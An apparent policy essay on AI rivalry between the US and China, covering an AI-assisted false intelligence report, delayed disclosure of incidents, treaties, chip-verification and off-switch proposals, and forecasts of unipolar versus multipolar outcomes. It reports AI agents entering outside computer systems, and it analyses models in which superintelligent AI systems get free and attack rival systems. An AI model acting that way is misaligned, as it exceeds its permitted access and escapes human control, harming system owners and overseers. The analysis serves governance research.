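The *Yinhe* and Belgrade incidents happened without chatbots, so we can't conclude from the ship episode alone that AI makes intelligence less reliable. We would need to compare how often analysts make serious mistakes with and without AI, and no such figures are public. AI does seem to have added one danger, though. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers might have questioned a weak conclusion sooner if it had appeared in rough notes.

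The episode also fits poorly with the idea that war becomes more likely because several powers hold advanced AI. The mistake required only the United States to have AI, and the Chinese ship could have belonged to a great power without any. Neither government was trying to stop the other from pulling ahead, as one would in a preventive war. The mistake was a misperception, closer to the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War.

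Rivalry may have contributed indirectly by encouraging the military to adopt AI before it had reliable checks. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials justify the speed partly by saying that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. Different parts of the military use different tools under different safety rules, and Schuler reports that the military has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

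Oversight has grown more slowly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Better staffing might not have caught this mistake. Officials did catch it, but aircraft were already in the air, and a faster military would leave less time to check.

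Opinion inside the armed forces is divided. A Pentagon official told reporters that AI should help troops find and strike targets faster. Officials at Special Operations Command, whose analyst later turned out to have written the false report, talked about using AI to give troops more time for other work.

After CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers cautiously to "potential AI-hallucination". It also cites reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators' statement did not independently establish either failure.

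*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted analysts in China but no government official. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that the two countries could prevent technical failures from turning into security crises without sharing algorithms or military models. A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents would be one way to do this. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington went ahead within a week of CNN's story, so news of the cancelled operation did not cause a breakdown in relations, but Beijing might have reacted differently if the operation had been carried out.

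### How late the public learns

The public often learns of these events months after they happen.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | September |
| The earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | 30 July |
| False report about the Chinese ship | Spring | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June | Late September |

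Several of these delays were innocent, because Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it searched for them. Others look more deliberate. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI publicly discussed one episode of unintended AI behaviour only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

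Comparing developers by their incident counts is unreliable because some disclose more than others. The four companies with known break-ins are all American. Chinese developers may have had fewer break-ins, searched for them less, or published less about them. A company that reviews 481 million records, as Anthropic eventually did, will also look worse than one that reviews none. Military mistakes are even harder to count, because outsiders can't distinguish armed forces that made no mistakes from those that successfully hid them.

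Slow disclosure matters more when capabilities spread quickly. About 97 days passed between the Australian breach and Albanese's announcement, slightly longer than Kimi's 93-day lag behind the best public model. By the time other developers and governments hear what went wrong with a frontier system, anyone may already be able to download one of similar ability.

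## Attempts at agreement between states and between companies

When one country's AI breaks into another country's computers, the victims may wait months for an explanation. In September 2026, the United States and China took a step towards shortening that wait by agreeing on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Together with other accords and declarations made within a year, the agreement allows a first test of the claim that cooperation weakens as powers multiply or their interests diverge.

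### The September summit

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington produced a short passage on AI from each government, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange in November. Both governments also promised a channel for AI incidents.

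Neither said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. Until this is settled, neither government can accuse the other of failing to report something.

The leaders' public statements seemed further apart than their governments' texts. On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this as some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not propose a specific one. China complained more specifically about American export controls on chips,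 which Washington did not lift. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

The dialogue grew out of trade diplomacy. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May, and China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during the September round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. An earlier attempt, a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024, led to no second round. Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledges the scepticism about official dialogue but still thinks AI belongs on the agenda, because a model built in either country can cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

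A communication channel helps most when the side responsible for an accident knows about it and wants to say so. But a saboteur could also claim that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose one in five serious intrusions is deliberate, governments always report accidents, and saboteurs claim an accident half the time. A report then lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 20% to 11%. If saboteurs always claim an accident, the chance stays at 20%. Evidence such as the AI agent's activity logs would make a report more convincing, but a government might not want to hand them over.

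### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the next meeting between the US and Chinese leaders, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

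On 16 November, at the start of the week of the meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. News also came that day of a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting their AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

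Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, but mentions no military pledge. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither of the other two accounts.

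Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, any sharing of testing methods or a working incident channel. The promised exchange may therefore have been only part of the hour the leaders spent together, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

If both governments accept the military pledge, it will go further than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* says that little cooperation followed the 2024 pledge. The new pledge would be hard to break because "involved" could mean anything from weighing the evidence for an hour to pressing a button on a computer's advice. The American plan to board a Chinese ship based on a false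 AI-assisted report would have complied, because people circulated the report and prepared the operation. Neither country could check whether a human had approved a strike by the other.

On the day of the meeting, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", as reported in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He called the technology almost completely good but said it had some bad elements that need careful management.

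### Wider agreements

The US government has asked more of American companies than of the Chinese government. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House set deadlines for the accord on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

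These are the only duties with deadlines that any of the year's new agreements place on frontier developers. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. An auditor that a company picks and pays also has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The six companies do not include Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model two days before the announcement.

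The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more signatories but requires less of them. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

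Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that Washington would resist a framework that had much force. China risks little by supporting one as long as it can expect the United States to refuse, so its support is not strong evidence that it would accept inspectors.

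### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In the United States, an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may be illegal. This could prevent agreements between companies, which might otherwise be easier to reach than agreements between governments because there are few companies and their leaders know one another.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk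 after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The subscribers must show that the companies agreed, not merely that they said or did similar things. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is not enough by itself, so a case built only on public statements looks weak. But if the subscribers proved an agreement, a good motive might not excuse the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said that question was for Congress.

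Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Both chief executives could be right, but about different kinds of talks. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous behaviour, or share a way to test for it, remain free to compete and may need only guidance. If they instead agree not to train a larger model before a certain date, they are withholding something from their customers. A waiver would matter most for this kind of agreement, but it would also be easiest to abuse, because the leading companies could use a joint pause to protect their position against smaller rivals.

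If companies face a trust dilemma, the private assurances they need from one another are therefore the riskiest thing to exchange. They can lawfully ask the government to restrain all of them at once. The Defense Production Act also allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Neither route covers Moonshot or any other Chinese developer, and Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

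### Whether more parties mean thinner agreements

The table lists the main arrangements, with the European Union's AI Act for comparison.

| Arrangement | Parties | Duties | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2 states | Discuss risks, report undefined incidents | None announced | None announced |
| US–China military pledge, as Bessent describes it | 2 states | Involve a human in major operations | None announced | None announced |
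| White House Accord | 6 companies named in the December deadlines | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December | Auditors whom the companies hire | None, as it is voluntary |
| Supply chain declaration | 10 states | Coordinate protection through five working groups | None announced | No immediate trade restrictions |
| Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | No common system | None announced |
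| UN framework | All states, if they agree | Not yet negotiated | Independent oversight proposed | Not yet negotiated |
| EU AI Act | 27 states | Binding rules for developers who sell in the EU | The European Commission can evaluate models | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two-party agreements are among the weakest and the one with 27 states is by far the strongest, so the number of parties does not explain the pattern. Numbers plausibly do matter when every party has to approve the text. If each party has an independent 10% chance of rejecting any given clause, two parties would keep about 16 clauses of a 20-clause draft, while 16 parties would keep about four. Negotiators may use phrases like "where appropriate" to keep a clause that some party would otherwise have rejected. EU governments avoided this problem because they had already agreed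 to pass such laws by majority vote and to let the Commission and the courts enforce them. Reaching that arrangement took them decades, and rival great powers have nothing similar.

The clash of interests is a better explanation. The United States and China have been negotiating on several subjects at once, so their agreements can be compared. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed in September to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two countries are also working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, mostly ones that neither considers sensitive. On AI, where each sees the other's gain as its own loss, they promised to talk. CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* similarly observed that the May summit set up a board for trade but seemed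 to leave advanced chips and AI "outside the room".

Coal is also easy to weigh, while there is no agreed way to count AI incidents. The agreements could differ because of what each side can check as much as what each side wants. These two causes are hard to separate, because governments work harder to invent checks for things they want to limit.

Trump and Xi may also not have wanted limits. Trump opposes strict regulation of AI at home and abroad, and claimed that China shared his position. If that is true, two governments that both think the danger is modest have agreed to carry on, rather than failed to cooperate. Their citizens may bear a risk that neither government takes seriously. The remedy would then be to change what the governments believe, which an inspection system cannot do.

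Whether companies agree also seems to depend on who asks. Google and Meta accepted duties with set dates from Washington but did not sign the vaguer Paris Call. Their reasons are not public, but the American government can help or hurt them far more than France can. Agreement comes most easily when it requires the least. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to speed up science with AI (IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)), which requires none of them to give anything up.

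All of these arrangements except the AI Act are less than a year old, and they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. They moderately support the claim that diverging interests weaken cooperation, but barely support the claim that adding parties is enough to weaken it.

### Proposals for something stronger

The most modest proposals would make using the incident channel a duty. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each side looks for security in a technological lead, the less secure it may become. Her remedy, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, includes exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating models. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also starts from communication. In May, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Brookings' *How the US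 and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) considers that a significant outcome.

A reporting duty can be verified only if it lists the events it covers, sets a deadline, and requires evidence that the other side can examine. Intrusions across a border are the easiest events to check because the victim has its own records. But the victim may not notice an intrusion, as happened at two of the organisations that Claude entered during Anthropic's tests. The other side would not learn of accidents inside a developer's own laboratory unless inspectors or employees could report them. A promise to keep models from non-state actors is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights.

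A limit on training would need much more. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes three measures that work together:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. Developers keep enough records of each training run to prove how they produced the model in the snapshot.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

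Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has ten million AI chips and uses 100,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses only 10,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% again requires examining about 3,000. Inspectors would therefore probably detect a large run by checking relatively few chips. Random checks cannot find chips that the country never declared, so inspections also depend on the third measure.

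*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods of detecting violations, so that verification does not rely on any single one. The methods use security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each method had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have about a 95% chance. This calculation depends on the methods being independent, and a government that controlled its chip factories and frightened its engineers into silence could defeat several at once.

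The most ambitious idea is shared control of computing with mutual off-switches, under which either power could halt the other's large data centres as well as its own. This could build on a design in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), in which a chip's firmware allows a limited amount of computing before the chip needs a new licence from a regulator. If every chip needed licences from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop the rest of the world's AI by refusing to renew them, without bombing anything. An automatic halt would also be much faster than diplomacy.

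Such a system would have to meet four conditions before either side could trust it. Each government must know where nearly all the other's advanced chips are. Engineers from both sides must be able to confirm that the switch works and that nobody can bypass it, without learning what the chips are computing. A halt must stop both sides equally. Essential services such as hospitals must run on separate chips or survive a shutdown, since otherwise using the switch would amount to an attack.

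The first condition is harder to meet for the United States than for China. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so by hiding one seventh of its own it would have about as much in secret as China has in total. China would therefore need very thorough inspections of American data centres, most of which belong to private companies, while the United States could tolerate a larger percentage of hidden chips in China.

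Equal treatment would also have unequal effects, because a full halt would idle about seven times as much American computing as Chinese. China would therefore have less to lose by threatening one. A government could use the switch for blackmail over Taiwan, or use it in a panic over a false report. If each holder has an independent 5% chance per year of halting everything by mistake, the yearly risk of a mistaken halt is about 10% with two holders and 23% with five. Requiring three of the five to agree cuts the risk to about 0.1%, but it also removes each power's ability to stop a dangerous project alone, which was the reason for having a switch.

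A small trial would be easier to accept. The two governments could put one jointly inspected data centre under dual licences and let each side's engineers try to defeat the controls. This would show whether the switch can work before the governments agree on anything else, though it would not show that either country had declared its other chips.

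## Forecasts, and the comparison with a world under one power

If agreements on AI stay as weak as those of 2026, rival powers will keep developing it under few constraints. Several groups of forecasters have estimated the chance of a war between great powers or an AI catastrophe in the coming decades. Very few have asked how those chances would differ if one power, rather than several, held advanced AI.

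### Forecasts of war

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, asks *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* As of September 2026, the combined forecast of about 3,300 people was 22%. Under the criteria in *When will World War Three start?*, such a war must kill at least 10 million people.

Smaller wars between great powers look more likely. A question listed beside Matthew Barnett's *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (2020) defines great powers by economic size, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The median forecast for the next war between two of them was April 2045, so the odds of a war by then were even, but only 19 people had answered. Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) is narrower, and 413 forecasters put the probability at 13.5% in November 2025.

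One of the war questions mentions AI. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* stood at 10%, with 36 forecasters. The question also counts a world war that happens before AGI arrives. If the forecasters expected AGI around 2030, their 10% covered about eleven years, or roughly 1% a year. That is about the same as the yearly risk implied by 22% before 2050, so the forecast would imply no added danger from AGI. Applying the 10% only to the five years after AGI would double the yearly risk to about 2%, but would misread the question.

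In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight experts from 72 countries (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). More than 40% expected a world war among great powers within ten years. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of war rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would go from zero to 100%.

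About nine in ten respondents expected two or more centres of power in 2036, and 58% expected AGI by then. Even if those groups overlapped as little as possible, almost half expected both. It is therefore fairly common for people who study strategy to expect a world with several powers and AGI.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's estimate in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and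 physical work.

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

Median forecasts hide large disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

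In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among specialists and about 2% among superforecasters. Their track records don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions from the tournament and found that the two groups did about equally well.

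Specialist knowledge helps with some long-range forecasts but not others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with later events. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, and nobody has a track record of predicting how superintelligence would affect either.

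### Racing against concentration

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the dangers of rivalry with those of concentrated power. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts estimated how likely various risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The risks included "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems, and "power centralization", defined as AI concentrating power and wealth in the hands of certain groups.

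| Risk | If existing practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |

If existing practices continue, the estimated risks from racing and from concentrated power are too close to tell apart, because each estimate has a margin of error of about five points or more. Precautions reduce the estimated risk from racing by more, even though it starts slightly lower. This suggests that the experts think a race is easier to curb than concentrated power, although each may have imagined different precautions.

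The definition of a catastrophe was broad, and $100 billion in losses, a million deaths or a permanent slide into authoritarian rule would each qualify. Power can also become concentrated inside each of several rival states, so the 18% is not the risk from a world with one power.

### Why the numbers don't answer the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts compared rapid progress with slow progress. They could also compare one power with several, but their answers would be hard to interpret, because whatever leads to several powers may itself change the risk.

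Suppose that rapid and slow progress are equally likely, that they carry the 10% and 2% risks of catastrophe in the institute's table, and that the number of powers does not affect either risk. Suppose also that several powers emerge 90% of the time when progress is slow, because leads stay small, but only 50% of the time when it is rapid. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5% in worlds with several powers and 9% in worlds with one, only because progress is more often slow in worlds with several powers.

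Forecasts of war have a similar problem. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could break out before either side takes AGI very seriously. If that war were large enough, it would count towards the 22% even though AI had little to do with it.

Estimates of how many powers there will be are also unstable. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asks whether the outcome will be a single dominant authority instead of a multipolar world. In November 2025 the estimated probability of a single authority was 33%, from 59 forecasters. About a year earlier it was 50%, from 54 forecasters, with a range of 17% to 74%.

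Even the chance of rapid progress is uncertain, partly because of how the institute asked about it. It asked the panel to predict what share of its own members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as if it were the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

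### One author's estimate of the outcomes

One author's published forecast gives about a 17% chance of a lasting world under one power, 25% of a lasting world with several powers, and 58% of existential catastrophe.

The author estimates a two in three chance that the leading AI project will aim for supremacy and a one in three chance that it will aim for shared power. In the author's estimate, a bid for supremacy has a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because it involves haste and invites attack, while an attempt at shared power has a three in four chance. Together, these estimates give a 17% chance of a bid for supremacy that avoids catastrophe, a 25% chance of an attempt at shared power that avoids it, and a 58% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how other inputs would change the result.

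| Inputs | One power | Several powers | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| The leader is equally likely to aim for either | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| Either aim avoids catastrophe half the time | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The author assumes rather than shows that a world with several powers is safer than one under a single power. The scenario with several powers also includes cases where the nuclear states build superintelligence together, or where a state that could dominate chooses to give its power away. A three-in-four chance may be reasonable for those cases but too high for rivals who keep competing.

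The calculation also assumes that each attempt either reaches its goal or ends in catastrophe. Yet in one of the author's scenarios, rivals discover a state's secret project and force it to join a shared one, so a bid for supremacy ends in a world with several powers.

### The case for several powers

Rivals can resist a tyrant, expose a mistake or preserve an alternative after one country fails. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several dangers of having only one power. That power might permanently impose its values on everyone, and its institutions might stagnate without competition. A single centre of AI development would also be a very attractive target for thieves and extortionists, and one accident there could affect the whole world.

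The post adds that supreme power attracts ruthless people. A well-meaning government that won the race would eventually have successors. If each new leader had a 5% chance of permanently ending free politics, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten would do so. Elections and courts could lower the 5%, but no foreign power could rescue the country if these safeguards failed.

The post also argues that centralised rule has historically gone together with totalitarianism and mass killing. The evidence comes from individual states, since by Bales's standard the world has never had only one power. Refugees from those states could reach neighbouring countries, which sometimes defeated the states in war. A tyranny without neighbours might therefore last longer than any in history.

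Having several powers protects people less if AI makes many of them authoritarian. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are already authoritarian. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People would then have fewer free countries to flee to, although rival dictators would still limit one another's reach.

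The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the case where AI systems themselves hold the power, and tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if a great many survive, about a tenth of them will take humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions of AI systems, as small states do in world politics.

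The argument depends on how many aligned systems humanity needs as allies. If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is, a 26% chance that at least two are, and only a 7% chance that at least three are. Ten systems are safer than one if two allies are enough, but slightly more dangerous if humanity needs three. If developers all used the same flawed training method, the systems might all be misaligned, and having ten would not help.

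Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that long wars between superintelligences could kill human bystanders. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, humanity might do better to take a one-time risk on a single system.

### The case for one power, and the danger of getting there

A lone power has no rival to race or fight. It could spend years testing a system without losing its lead. It could also keep dangerous technologies out of most people's hands, which matters a great deal if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true. It wouldn't need a treaty to stop a practice that harmed everyone.

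*Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions another argument for supremacy, that the United States has a temporary chance to spread Enlightenment values across the world before China catches up or sabotages its efforts. This argument depends on American institutions surviving the victory. The United States is one of the eight democracies in the panel's forecast, and controlling the world's only superintelligence would tempt a government to abuse its power more than ordinary rapid progress would.

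A lone power's safety advantage is greatest for dangers that come from competition or uncontrolled access to technology. It has no such advantage when its own leaders misjudge an AI system, because nobody outside could correct them.

The benefits of having one power come only after it has won. Before then, rivals who expect permanent defeat have a motive for preventive war, and the leader has a reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.5% per year with several powers and 0.1% with one, but that the struggle for supremacy has a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe. Seeking supremacy would then lower the cumulative risk only after about 56 years. If the struggle carried a 5% risk, it would take about 13 years.

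None of these inputs is known, but the example shows that a world under one power could be safer once established and still be a bad goal, especially if several powers could lower their yearly risk through better agreements.

### Whether several superintelligences could coexist

Several powers can check each other only if the leader doesn't eliminate the rest first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will survive the "polarity problem". Their basic model has two AI systems, and three of its four parameters affect the result:

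- A is the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable its rival.
- D is the time the rival needs to put a complete defence in place.
- L is how far the rival lags behind the leader.

The fourth parameter, the time each system takes to get free and become able to plan an attack or a defence, is the same for both and cancels out. Start the clock when the leader has reached that point. Its attack comes after time A. The rival reaches the same stage after time L and finishes its defence after L + D. The leader therefore ends up alone if

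A < L + D

Suppose the leader's attack takes 30 days, and a rival 15 days behind needs three days to defend itself. The rival is safe on day 18, twelve days before the attack would finish, so both systems survive. If the rival is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes six days, the leader wins long before the rival can begin its defence. When these times are uncertain by a few days, the leader still ends up alone only about 0.3% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

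In the model, the attacker has the advantage because the rival starts late and must make up the time. If attack and defence both take 30 days, a rival that starts even one day late cannot defend itself in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence may well take longer than attack, partly because attackers tend to have the advantage in cyberwarfare when neither side has invested much. This gives them some reason to expect a world with one superintelligence, although they would prefer a world with several.

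If an attack took 30 days and a defence took three, OpenAI's lag of about eight days behind Anthropic in November would be short enough for both systems to survive, but Kimi's 93-day lag would be too long. No current model could carry out such an attack, and these lags are based on public release dates, which may be a poor guide to the lag between secret projects.

Governments with nuclear weapons also start with a defence already in place, as long as their second-strike capability survives.

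The basic model assumes that the leader always attacks. In a more detailed version, each system weighs what it would gain from victory against what it would lose from failure. If victory is worth 100 to the leader, peaceful coexistence 50 and a failed attack 0, the leader attacks only when its chance of success is above 50%. A leader with an independent 80% chance of disabling each rival would attack one rival but not four, because its chance of disabling all four is 41%. Adding rivals therefore makes the balance more stable in this model, whereas it usually increases the danger in the probability models.

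Uncertainty about who is ahead also encourages restraint, because a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself and less reason to expect its own attack to succeed. In Fearon's bargaining model, hidden strength can cause war, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the systems won't bargain, so better information can't help them reach a deal. If AI makes promises binding, that assumption fails and openness about strength becomes more useful.

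Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that increasing the number of AI projects may not make people safer overall. More projects would shorten the lags between them, making it more likely that several superintelligences survive. But they point out that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable such systems before they act.

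### Between one power and many

One way to try to end the race between several powers while keeping their checks on one another is an agreement among a small group of them. They could jointly restrict access to dangerous technologies, and each could still resist another that tried to dominate. The agreement would be as hard to verify and enforce as other AI treaties, except that it would involve fewer parties than a worldwide treaty. It would work best if the members were close in strength, since a member with a large lead might leave.

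A joint international project would go further. The nuclear states might move all frontier development into one inspected data centre and build a superintelligence that serves them all. Members would no longer race each other, and none would have to guess what the others were building.

The members would still have to decide when to use what they built. If each of five members had a veto, they would stop almost every harmful release but also block 58% of good ones, assuming the error rates used earlier for the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote would let through only about 3% of harmful releases and block about 3% of good ones. Great powers would probably still insist on vetoes, as they did in the UN Security Council, because otherwise a majority could use the AI against them.

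A joint project also creates a single target for thieves and a single place where an accident could happen. If a member copied the system and left, everyone would have nearly the same AI at the same time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the lag would then be close to zero, so the members' survival would depend on whether defence was faster than attack. Improving defences before starting the project would therefore make a breakup less dangerous.

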